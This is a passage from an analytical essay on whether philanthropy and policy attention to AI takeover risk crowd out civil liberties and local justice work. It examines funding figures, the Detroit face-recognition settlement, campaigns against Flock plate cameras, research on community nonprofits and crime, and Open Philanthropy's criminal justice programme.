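They also deny that the conclusion follows from these effects, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they allow that some distraction may occur. Someone worried about takeover may see no use in removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, though it is a sensible priority for someone worried about discrimination. They therefore find the argument largely unsupported, without calling it false.

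One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter helped start the dispute. This affiliation, which the paper lists, is a reason to check the reasoning with some care. The finite-attention argument calls for the same care, because Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote it with Richards, is a vice president at Google.

The reasoning has a weakness regardless of who wrote it. Swoboda and his colleagues often conclude from a lack of evidence for one cause that another was responsible. Their ChatGPT explanation is plausible, but they do not measure how much of the investment it explains. An apology for an embarrassing product also reveals little about what a company tells ministers in private. The critics are making the causal claim, so it is fair to expect them to support it, and records of lobbying meetings would be a good place to look. Until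 someone checks those records, Thorstad's charge is neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Legislative time

Legislatures are the most plausible place for work on takeover risk to take resources away from civil rights work, because their time and staff are the most strictly limited. It would be good evidence of this if hearings, bills or staff hours devoted to civil rights fell in legislatures that took up takeover risk, compared with similar legislatures that did not.

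The evidence consists of individual cases, which support different answers. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Grunewald reasoned that if existential risk had crowded out other concerns, the order would have neglected them. But the order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

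The British summit at Bletchley Park a few days later fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, though weaker than the evidence from the executive order. He argued that international summits tend to focus on global dangers, much as environmental summits discuss climate change more than litter. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to address bias and misinformation.

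That defence holds only if the national governments then did the work. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* objected that whoever gets attention also gets power. A minister who has spent a year preparing a summit on extreme risks has contacts, officials and commitments in that field, which may shape what the government does next.

In AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper, Müller and Spielkamp also write that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. The placement is good evidence of access, and few local justice organisations could pay for anything similar. But Müller and Spielkamp do not identify any civil rights proposal that Heinrich dropped or never considered as a result.

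Events since then don't clearly support either side. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its protections against bias and its safety-testing rules. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Newsom, whose 2024 veto Swoboda and his colleagues cite, signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots and vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of automated systems in discipline and firing.

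Business lobbying explains the employment bill's failure that autumn better than competition from takeover risk does. Legislators found time for the bill and passed it in both houses. Employers had opposed it, and Newsom's stated reason for vetoing it was that its notification rules were too broad. A critic could still see the pattern they had predicted, since the state enacted a law on hypothetical catastrophes but none on biased decisions at work.

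Laws can also conflict even when there is time to pass them all. Richards and his colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models openly. Such limits might make sense as a way to stop a dangerous system from spreading beyond anyone's control, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models for bias and could entrench the largest companies. In a smaller example, researchers who had to fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk might think less about whether their models reinforce social prejudice. These drawbacks depend on the content of a particular rule, so a civil liberties group could oppose that rule without opposing all research on takeover.

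### Researchers' careers

A survey of applicants whom AI safety programmes narrowly rejected would be good evidence of whether takeover research diverts people from civil rights work, because their later jobs would indicate what the successful applicants would otherwise have done.

AI safety has added too few workers to have taken a large share of the legal profession. By the rough counts given earlier, the field grew by about 700 full-time workers between 2022 and 2025. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. Even if all 700 had been American lawyers, which is far from true, the profession would have lost about one in 1,900 of its members.

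Many recruits also seem to have come from effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They would probably otherwise have taken jobs in global health, animal welfare or research on other catastrophes.

Work on takeover risk is more likely to draw away the few people with skills that both fields need. A computer scientist who can work out why a language model deceives its users could probably also audit the software a court uses to decide who gets bail. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on funders of work on extreme AI risks, finds their giving unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. A graduate student choosing between the two fields will find more stipends for work on takeover risk, which was Timnit Gebru's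 complaint.

Funding changed what Thorstad, a talented philosopher, worked on. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he started working on longtermism because of a job. The job was a research post at Oxford that he took in 2020, funded mainly by effective altruists. His other subject was how people with limited time and information should reason. He has since become one of longtermism's leading academic critics, reaching conclusions his funders would not have chosen, and now holds a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main funders of AI safety. Nothing in his account suggests that he would otherwise have worked for a civil rights group.

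### Donors' money

Justice groups lose whatever share of takeover research money would otherwise have gone to them. There is no good estimate of that share, but even a low one could matter a great deal to local organisations. If it were 1 per cent of 2025's $566 million in AI safety funding, justice groups would have lost nearly $6 million. At 10 per cent they would have lost about $57 million, more than the combined income of the hundred small groups in the earlier illustration.

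How much work on takeover risk takes resources away from civil rights work probably differs widely between donors. Competition is likely to be most direct at large general foundations, where the same staff might choose between a proposal on AI takeover and one on discrimination. Grunewald looked at two of these foundations, Ford and MacArthur, and found no decline in support for groups working on present harms.

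The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year ($570,000 over five years, awarded in 2021) to about $443,000 a year ($1.33 million over three years, awarded in August 2023). Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 in 2023 and increased its support for AI for the People, a racial justice group. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

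Grunewald cautioned that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the effect of the 2023 publicity might not have appeared yet. MacArthur may also have made its decisions before the publicity began. Three years later, slow approval is a weak explanation. Both foundations have since joined the Humanity AI pledge, and Gebru's institute was among the first groups to receive money from its pooled fund. This looks more like the growing supply Häggström described than the fixed one, although ChatGPT and the wealth of the AI companies may have done more to increase it than warnings of extinction did.

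These grants went to organisations that study or campaign about AI, so they are weak evidence about funding for a bail fund or a tenants' group. Such groups could even be losing money to AI ethics work. If a foundation pays for its new AI programme out of its existing racial justice budget, local organisations will have less to apply for, whatever happens to takeover research. Comparing those foundations' non-AI justice grants before and after 2023 would show whether this has happened.

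Donors who follow effective altruism would most likely give to global health instead. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety that the movement had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps billions, away from work that saves a life for about $5,000. The host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that Open Philanthropy still gave about twice as much to global health as to AI safety in 2024. Its donors' alternatives also included criminal justice reform, so the share for justice groups was not always zero.

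Other donors came to philanthropy because AI frightened them. Some might otherwise have given the money to a university or an art museum, or kept it invested. When told that society can pursue both causes, critics usually answer, as in a piece published by The Wire Science, that "in practice, money and attention are finite." Any one donor's fortune is finite, but most rich people give away much less than they could, so a new cause can increase the total they give.

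Justice groups could also lose donations because of how the term "AI safety" is used. Thorstad argues that researchers and funders concerned with extinction have captured the term, which makes it harder to raise money for dangers such as military AI or the mass theft of data by foreign governments. A donor who wants to protect people from harmful AI, but has no firm view about takeover, might give to an AI safety fund expecting it to cover face recognition as well. If most of her money went to research on controlling future systems, it would have been diverted from civil liberties work without anyone persuading her to stop supporting that work. Asking donors to such funds what they thought they were paying for would show how common this is.

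Critics of takeover funding do not always want the money to go to justice groups instead. Thorstad wants philanthropists to spend less on existential risk. In the same interview, he said he had become more worried about authoritarianism in the United States and felt that some of his own civil liberties were under threat. But he thought poverty and global health were probably more pressing, given their scale, and suggested that donors could fund, for example, malaria nets and direct cash transfers.

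## What do civil liberties and local justice groups achieve with their money?

Civil liberties groups have restricted how some police forces use face recognition, and they have helped persuade hundreds of American towns and counties to cancel contracts for licence-plate cameras. Other local nonprofits, which run youth clubs, job training and neighbourhood projects, appear to have reduced murder. Sociologists have estimated the size of that effect, but it is much harder to estimate the value of an extra dollar given to a group that sues or lobbies.

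### The harms on record

Face-recognition software compares a suspect's picture with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs and returns the closest faces, whether or not the suspect is in the database. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list fourteen publicly known cases between 2019 and 2025 in which American police arrested the wrong person after a false match. Most of the victims were Black. One was an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Another, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault someone else committed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

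The Federation counted at least nine such arrests by March 2026. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). These counts are probably too low, because police often don't have to disclose that software picked out the suspect. The Oklahoma woman was arrested in 2021, and the ACLU added her case to its list about five years later.

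Licence-plate cameras affect far more people. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that record the plate, make and colour of passing cars, and police can search records from far beyond their own city (Michigan Public, 2026). A Los Angeles city audit alleged that in two months police had investigated the owners of 161 cars that Flock's system had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). The Berkeley PAB (2026), which oversees that city's police, described another California city where a search setting had been on for more than a year without the police department's knowledge. More than 250 agencies had used it to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches.

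Most of those searches probably had no effect on the drivers, so the figure isn't comparable to a count of wrongful arrests. The danger comes from the few searches that officers run for private reasons or that lead police to the wrong car. In Lufkin, Texas, one officer faces 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data.

Faulty decisions about public benefits have also harmed many people. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software that flagged about 40,000 people for unemployment fraud, and the state seized wages and tax refunds from many of them. Officials later reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93 per cent were wrong. In housing, the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle a claim that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic renters in Massachusetts who used housing vouchers.

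The evidence on bail is harder to interpret. Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied these scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had been labelled higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company that made the software replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both claims can be true. Researchers have since proved that when two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, an imperfect tool can't in general give both groups the same error rates and also make a given score mean the same risk for each. Campaigners against these scores therefore have to argue for a standard of fairness as well as for better software.

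### From Robert Williams's arrest to new rules in Detroit

In 2018 somebody stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned Robert Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. Detectives put his picture in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts that in January 2020 police arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

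Williams first wanted an apology and a change of policy. When he got neither, he turned to the ACLU of Michigan, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In April 2021 the ACLU, its Michigan branch and a University of Michigan law clinic sued the city, its police chief and the detective. The two sides settled in June 2024.

The new rules deal mainly with line-ups. Software that searches for similar faces will often return an innocent person who looks like the thief. If police then show a witness that person's photograph among photographs of people who look less like the thief, the witness will tend to choose it, which seems to confirm the match. An ACLU lawyer called this a "rigged lineup". Under the agreement, Detroit police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone (ACLU, *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement*, 2024). They need independent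 evidence first, and even then they may not use the photograph that the software returned. Witnesses see one photograph at a time and state how confident they are.

Before seeking an arrest warrant, a detective must document evidence other than the software's match and the line-up, and two supervisors must sign off. Investigators must also record how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but failed to match, which a defence lawyer would want to know. The city had to audit its warrants back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

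The rules protect Detroit's roughly 640,000 residents and anyone else its police investigate. Williams himself lived in the suburb of Farmington Hills.

Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that one of the nine searches produced a lead and none broke the department's policy.

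The police department attributes the fall to the policy changes that followed the settlement. But the 2024 total includes the six months before the settlement, so something else had probably already reduced the number of searches. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the police chief announced tighter rules in August 2023, after officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. The lawsuit was under way by then and may have influenced him, though Woodruff's arrest was itself a scandal.

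The failure of Detroit's earlier rules is a reason to value court enforcement. Under the department's policy since 2019, a facial recognition match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Police arrested Williams and Woodruff anyway, because a tainted line-up counted as further evidence. The 2024 agreement closed that gap and gave a judge the power to act on violations.

The cost of the case is less clear. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that Detroit paid Williams $300,000. The city also paid attorneys' fees, but the ACLU's summary doesn't give the amount. Detroit police made three known wrongful arrests after false matches in the six years from 2017, when the city bought the software, to 2023. If arrests would have continued at that rate and the agreement stops them, it will prevent two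 in its four years. If the lawsuit cost $1 million, that is $500,000 per arrest prevented, or $50,000 if the true number of wrongful arrests was ten times the known number. Neither figure accounts for the city's reimbursement of legal fees, which would lower the cost to the ACLU's donors.

Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has since written a similar protection into state law. Nearly seven million people live there, so if the Detroit agreement helped persuade the state's legislators, Williams's suit may have done more good in Indiana than in Michigan.

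Williams most wanted Detroit police to give up face recognition, and they did not. The department has completed the audit but did not immediately provide a summary when BridgeDetroit asked for one. The Detroit agreement also doesn't bind other police forces in Michigan. About 580 agencies and their subdivisions have access to the state's face-search database, according to the EFF.

### Clearview, city bans and the campaign against Flock

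In May 2022, the ACLU won one of its biggest victories against a private company, a settlement with Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face-search engine. The ACLU and several community groups had sued under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces. Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide, and to keep it from Illinois police for five years, until 2027. Police in other states could still buy access.

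Campaigners have also persuaded more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions to ban police use of face recognition. Other places have adopted oversight ordinances, which require the police to disclose surveillance equipment and get the council's approval before buying it. Lawmakers can later weaken or repeal these laws. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022 for violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using it without specific permission, then loosened the rule a year later.

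The campaign against Flock has spread much faster than the face-recognition bans did. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that litigates without charge, lists 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list excludes governments that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier. Secure Justice, a small anti-surveillance group in Oakland whose separate count includes suspensions, recorded 90 Flock terminations in August 2026, about four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). In November, San Diego's council reversed its position and voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

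Opposition to Flock's cameras comes from both parties. Two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the cameras as state surveillance, and days later his transport department barred them from state highways. Texas blocked state agencies from paying for them.

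The groups that campaigned against Flock can claim only part of the credit for the cancellations. According to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026), one resident's public records request exposed the searches and led the council in Pflugerville, Texas, to cancel. The reasons in the Institute for Justice's database vary. Many councils cited residents' complaints, but Hewitt, Texas, had lost state funding for the cameras, and Itasca County, Minnesota, called them "easy money to cut". Maries County, Missouri, cancelled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

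Cancellations also don't measure how much surveillance has fallen. Flock says that in 2026 it has gained about ten new city partnerships for every one it failed to renew. If that ratio applies to the 165 cancellations Secure Justice had counted by late August, Flock would have gained about 1,650 partners, a third of the 5,000 communities it says use its products. Flock has not published the number of new partners. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some cameras stayed in service after towns cancelled, and that police have had to unplug or remove them. Other towns may change supplier, although Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its cameras and decided not to replace them, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026).

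Each town's cancellation affects other places too, because Flock's product is a shared network. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city was not renewing its contract because the cameras had become "less useful" now that other governments had left.

### Why advocacy is hard to measure

To estimate what a dollar of advocacy buys, a funder has to decide how much credit each group gets for a shared victory. If the ACLU, the law clinic and the police chief each claimed all of the improvement in Detroit, their claims would add up to three times the actual improvement. Giving a group full credit overstates its effect, but giving it none ignores the possibility that the Detroit suit would never have succeeded without the ACLU's lawyers. It is more useful to ask whether the victory would have come later, or in a weaker form, without the extra money.

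Publicity also makes advocacy look better than it is. Groups announce the cases they win and say less about campaigns that fail, so an average of famous victories leaves out the money spent on defeats. Victories can also be reversed. New Orleans's complete ban lasted about nineteen months, and an evaluator who had treated it as permanent would have greatly exaggerated its value. Sometimes the groups themselves change position. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American nonprofit, spent years promoting risk scores as a fairer alternative to cash bail, then withdrew its support in 2020 because of concerns about racial bias. An evaluator might have counted the money spent spreading those tools as a success in 2017 but as a failure in 2021.

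Some victories have drawbacks that campaigners leave out. Police credit license plate readers with recovering stolen cars and finding suspects, and the cameras helped locate the body of the man suspected of a shooting at Brown University. If a town solves fewer crimes after removing its cameras, an estimate of the campaign's benefit should subtract the resulting harm to victims.

On the other hand, counting only lawsuits and laws understates what the groups achieve, because it misses deterrence. If a police chief reads about Detroit's settlement and decides not to buy face-recognition software, no one records any wrongful arrests this prevents. And if most people who are wrongfully arrested never learn that software picked them out, the number of known cases is too low, and so is any estimate of how many a new rule prevents.

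A case that sets a legal precedent can have a much larger effect, good or bad, than the money its client receives. Williams's settlement set no precedent because it ended the case without a ruling on whether the arrest was lawful. The Institute for Justice is seeking rulings on warrantless searches of license plate data in two federal suits, against Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California. A win on appeal could restrict police in several states, but a loss could make later challenges harder for every other group.

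These biases don't predictably cancel out. Simple counts probably understate the benefit of a settlement like Detroit's, where the rules are enforceable and the victims are hard to find. They probably overstate the benefit of the Flock campaign, where many people contributed and some towns may buy other cameras.

### Local nonprofits and violent crime

Researchers can measure the effect of local nonprofits more directly when the aim is to reduce crime, because cities record crimes every year. The main study, *Community and the Crime Decline* (Sharkey, Torrats-Espinosa and Takyar, 2017), tracked 264 large American cities from 1990 to 2013, while the average murder rate fell by more than half. Over the same years, the number of "community" nonprofits rose from about 14 to 52 per 100,000 residents. This category covers crime prevention, neighbourhood development, drug-abuse programmes, job training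 and activities for young people.

Simply comparing cities would be misleading because people start community nonprofits where crime is bad, and in these data, cities with more of them do have more crime. Sharkey and his colleagues first compared each city with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between cities. But a sudden rise in violence might still prompt residents to start new groups, so the researchers then looked for growth in community nonprofits that was unrelated to crime.

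An instrumental-variable estimate of how community groups affect murder used the number of nonprofits devoted to the arts, medical research and the environment. When local donors and governments have more money to give, all kinds of charity tend to grow, including those that work on violence. Ten more arts, medical and environmental groups per 100,000 residents were associated with about 5.8 more community groups and a murder rate roughly 5 per cent lower the next year. If the arts, medical and environmental groups have no direct effect on murder, the 5.8 community groups must account for the whole fall, which is about 9 per cent for every ten community groups.

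The table gives the estimated fall in crime for every ten additional community nonprofits per 100,000 residents.

| Crime | Year to year, without the instrument | Year to year, with the instrument | Change from 1990 to 2013, with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| All violent crime | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Property crime | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The estimate for murder is the most reliable. It remained statistically significant in all seven alternative analyses that Sharkey and his colleagues ran, including one that controlled for the number of police, while the estimate for violent crime as a whole lost significance in five. Murder figures also depend less on whether victims report a crime or police record it.

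The assumption about orchestras and cancer charities is the weak point. Growing prosperity may both bring arts groups to a city and reduce its crime, and the estimated effect of community nonprofits would then include the effects of prosperity. Sharkey and his colleagues found only a weak link between arts groups and unemployment, and nonprofits founded in later years did not predict crime in earlier ones. Those checks help, but unemployment is a crude measure of gentrification, which could push poor residents out without creating many jobs. If gentrification explains part of the result, the true effect is smaller than 9 per cent.

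The paper's estimates for particular kinds of nonprofit need more caution. One additional drug-abuse nonprofit per 100,000 residents appears to cut murder by 23 per cent, but the different kinds of nonprofit tend to grow together, so an estimate based on drug-abuse groups alone also includes the effect of the others. A footnote in the paper explains that a category that makes up a tenth of the total will therefore seem about ten times as effective per group.

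These cities averaged 9.5 murders per 100,000 residents in 2013. Ten more groups in a city of 100,000 would therefore prevent about 0.9 murders a year, along with about 40 violent crimes of all kinds and 150 property crimes. If each group spent $400,000 a year, the income assumed for local organisations earlier, each murder prevented would cost about $4.7 million, and the same spending would also reduce other crimes. In a city with four times the average murder rate, the cost would be about $1.2 million. These figures are illustrations, because Sharkey and his colleagues counted organisations and did not study their budgets. Their results also don't show what happens when a donor doubles an existing group's income.

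Later experiments on single programmes partly support the finding. In a trial published in 2018, researchers randomly chose which of 541 vacant lots in Philadelphia to clean up. In the poorest neighbourhoods, gun violence around the cleaned-up lots fell by 29 per cent. In a 2024 study of READI Chicago, which offered jobs and therapy to men at high risk of being shot or of shooting someone, there was no statistically significant change in the main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent, but after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, the drop could still plausibly be due to chance.

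None of this research measures the work of bail funds or civil liberties litigators. Some of the groups it describes want things that civil liberties groups oppose. Sharkey and his colleagues mention neighbourhood organisations that ask for more policing and a Hollywood business association formed to pay for extra security. A funder persuaded by their results would have more reason to support a youth club or a drug-treatment centre than a lawsuit over face recognition.

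Sharkey, quoted by Schoenberger, advises governments and philanthropists to go "city to city, block to block" and find the communities that lack such institutions. That would direct money to the places most vulnerable to a rise in violence, but many of those places would have no established group to receive it, so donors would first have to help residents create one.

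## What happened when a funder of AI safety also paid for criminal justice reform?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded AI safety and criminal justice reform at the same time. It tried to estimate what its justice grants achieved per dollar and compared the result with what the same money could do in poor countries. In 2021 it gave up the justice programme because global health looked more cost-effective.

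The programme began with an argument about timing. In *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that several people had told the foundation's staff about a brief political opening for reform in the United States. Governments were short of money, crime was low, and some conservatives had taken up a cause that progressives had long supported. Prison also caused a great deal of suffering, and some promising approaches had few donors. Karnofsky conceded that other causes had higher stakes or fewer donors, but thought they generally lacked such an opening.

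### The bet on Chloe Cockburn

In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn, a civil rights lawyer who had worked at the ACLU, as its first programme officer for a specific cause. It described the new programme as largely a bet on her. For some small, low-risk grants, it let her skip the usual step of explaining her reasoning to colleagues.

Cockburn looked for small organisations with strong leaders and little money. Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021) quotes her as saying she wanted to be a group's "first believer". Her best-known example is the Florida Rights Restoration Coalition, which received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016. Two years later it led a successful ballot campaign to restore voting rights to people who had been in prison. Cockburn did not credit the foundation with the victory, since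 the coalition's leader, Desmond Meade, had already worked on the issue for years.

In the same year she made a grant to Voice of the Experienced, a New Orleans group that campaigns for the rights of former prisoners. The grant was well above the group's operating budget, and she says the group went on to win major changes in law and policy. This is some evidence that small groups can absorb large sums, but it comes from the person who chose the group, and she admits that such grants don't always work.

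Many later grants were larger. Nuño Sempere's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022) lists several from the second half of 2019. Texas Organizing Project, a community organising group, received $4.2 million, and Essie Justice Group, led by women with relatives in prison, received $3 million. The education fund of Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, received $2.5 million, partly for campaigns to hold prosecutors to account. By a rough count, only about $24 million of the programme's grants before the spin-out paid for work in particular cities, and much of the money therefore went to state or national efforts.

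Published totals for the programme range from $130 million to $250 million because they cover different things. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, put the total at more than $130 million over six years, excluding the money the foundation then provided to turn the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact. Sempere counted $199.6 million from 2013 to 2021, including the Just Impact grant, which Open Philanthropy listed at $52.9 million. Without that grant, his total is $146.7 million, close to the figure of over $150 million that Cockburn gave in the Aspen Institute's *An Interview with Chloe Cockburn of Just Impact Advisors*.

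That leaves a gap of up to $17 million between the foundation's figure and Sempere's. Grants made before 2015 may explain some of it. Sempere also suspected that the foundation's website, which showed a total of $138.8 million when he wrote, was less up to date than its grants database. Inside Philanthropy's figure of more than $250 million includes about $100 million that other donors gave on the team's advice.

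### A hundredfold return

The foundation valued averting a year of prison at $50,000 and a year of jail at $100,000. It wanted benefits worth at least 100 times the cost of a grant, so it would pay at most $500 to avert a year of prison and $1,000 for a year of jail. Staff lowered their estimate of a grant's benefit if the campaign might fail or if other groups deserved part of the credit. They applied the rule only where they could make such an estimate.

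Suppose a campaign would prevent 10,000 years of imprisonment if it succeeded. If it had a 40 per cent chance of success and half the credit belonged to the grant, the expected benefit would be 2,000 years. The foundation could then justify a grant of up to $1 million.

The factor of 100 came from a comparison with cash transfers. People in rich countries have about 100 times the income of the very poor families who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly. If an extra dollar matters more to people who have less, it should do roughly 100 times as much good for those families. A justice grant that met the rule was therefore about as good as giving the money to those families.

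In 2019 the foundation provisionally raised its standard for new programmes to benefits worth about 1,000 times the cost. It now expected that GiveWell's top charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets, could use much more money with about that level of benefit. This lowered the most it could pay to prevent a year of prison from $500 to $50.

In a 2020 interview that Sempere quotes, Cockburn said the foundation roughly estimated her programme's benefits at about 250 times its cost. That was two and a half times the original standard but a quarter of the new one. She thought the true figure was higher because the moment was unusually good for reform and the estimate left out many benefits. She also suggested that averting a year of jail could be worth $250,000. Even if averted jail time had been the grants' only benefit, using that value would have raised the estimate only to 625,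 still below the new standard.

### Why the programme lost its place

Robinson and Berger said the 2021 spin-out was meant to put more of the foundation's money into global health, such as malaria nets in Africa and cleaner air in South Asia. They praised Cockburn's team for influencing the field's priorities, attracting other donors and contributing to some notable wins. They still called criminal justice reform "important, valuable, and broadly underfunded", and Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform (Closed)* later repeated the phrase.

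Their account is evidence that AI safety did not take the justice programme's money. If the foundation had closed its AI programme in 2021 and kept the same ranking of causes, the money would more likely have bought malaria nets than paid for bail reform. The foundation could have kept funding both AI safety and justice reform, but it thought the justice money would do more good elsewhere.

Critics can still object that AI safety did not have to pass the same test. The foundation compared justice reform with malaria nets because both belonged to its global health and wellbeing portfolio. It kept work on the far future separate under a policy called worldview diversification, which divides money among different moral outlooks without converting every benefit into one unit. A justice programme with an estimated return of 250 closed because it fell short of 1,000, while AI grants needed no such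 figure. Defenders of the policy would answer that AI grants should not be ranked this way because any figure would be mostly guesswork, but that uncertainty is also a reason to doubt the grants.

Sempere's colleagues suggested that the foundation might have funded justice reform partly to look less strange to outsiders wary of its work on AI. If so, its AI work would have brought money to justice groups. Staff at the foundation told Sempere that other explanations fitted better, including early cost estimates and what they hoped to learn from the justice work.

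### Sempere's model, input by input

Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, estimated the cost of reducing imprisonment across the United States. He gave each input a range that he thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The distributions he used include a few high values, which pull up the averages in the table.

| Input | Range | Average |
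|---|---|---|
| People in prison or jail | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 1.96 million |
| Reduction in that number | 25% to 75% | 46% |
| QALYs lost per year inside | 0.2 to 6 | 1.9 |
| Years by which the money speeds up reform | 5 to 50 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | 4% |
| Share of the credit due to the money | 50% to 100% | 72% |
| Total cost | $2 billion to $20 billion | $8.1 billion |

Multiplying the first six averages gives about 990,000 QALYs. Dividing the average cost by that number gives about $8,160 per QALY.

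The estimate of QALYs lost per year in prison is on the high side, which makes reform look more cost-effective. A loss of 0.2 QALYs would make a year in prison 80 per cent as good as a year of ordinary life, while a loss of 6 would make it so bad that five good years would only just make up for it. The average of 1.9 means a year in prison does nearly twice as much harm as losing a year of healthy life. If a prison year is half as good as a year outside, as Open Philanthropy had assumed, the cost rises to about $30,500 per QALY.

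Sempere first reported an average cost of $76,000 per QALY, which made reform look more than nine times as expensive. He had calculated the cost per QALY in each simulated case and then averaged the results. That gives too much weight to cases in which the money achieves almost nothing, because dividing by a tiny benefit produces an enormous cost.

Suppose, as a simpler example, that $1 million has an even chance of buying 10 QALYs, at $100,000 each, or 1,000 QALYs, at $1,000 each. The average of the two prices is $50,500, but a donor can expect 505 QALYs for the $1 million, or one for about $1,980. Commenters pointed out the mistake, and Sempere added the ratio of the averages to his article, though he recommended looking at the full ranges instead.

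He also modelled a campaign to reduce the number of people held at Rikers Island, New York City's jail complex. He assumed the campaign would cost $5 million to $15 million and have a 7 to 50 per cent chance of freeing a quarter to three quarters of the 5,000 to 10,000 inmates. For malaria nets, he assumed that saving a life costs $3,000 to $10,000. For cash transfers, he assumed that doubling a poor person's consumption for a year costs about $120 to $960 and is worth 0.2 to 1.3 QALYs.

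| Use of the money | Average cost divided by average QALYs | Range of cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic reform | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
| Rikers-type campaign | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| Cash transfers | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Malaria nets | $245 | $90 to $800 |

By these averages, systemic reform costs about 33 times as much per QALY as malaria nets, but the Rikers campaign costs only 3.4 times as much and is nearly as cost-effective as cash transfers. The Rikers result is close to the foundation's rough estimate that its programme was a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the typical grant was more like a focused campaign against one jail or a small contribution to a national movement. Sempere thought it fair to judge the larger grants by his estimate for systemic reform.

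### What the model leaves out

Sempere's main model describes a future effort that would cost 10 to 100 times the foundation's $200 million, with a guess at its chance of success. It does not measure what the $200 million achieved. The Florida campaign, perhaps the best-known victory of any grantee, would have no value in the model because it restored voting rights and did not shorten anyone's time in prison.

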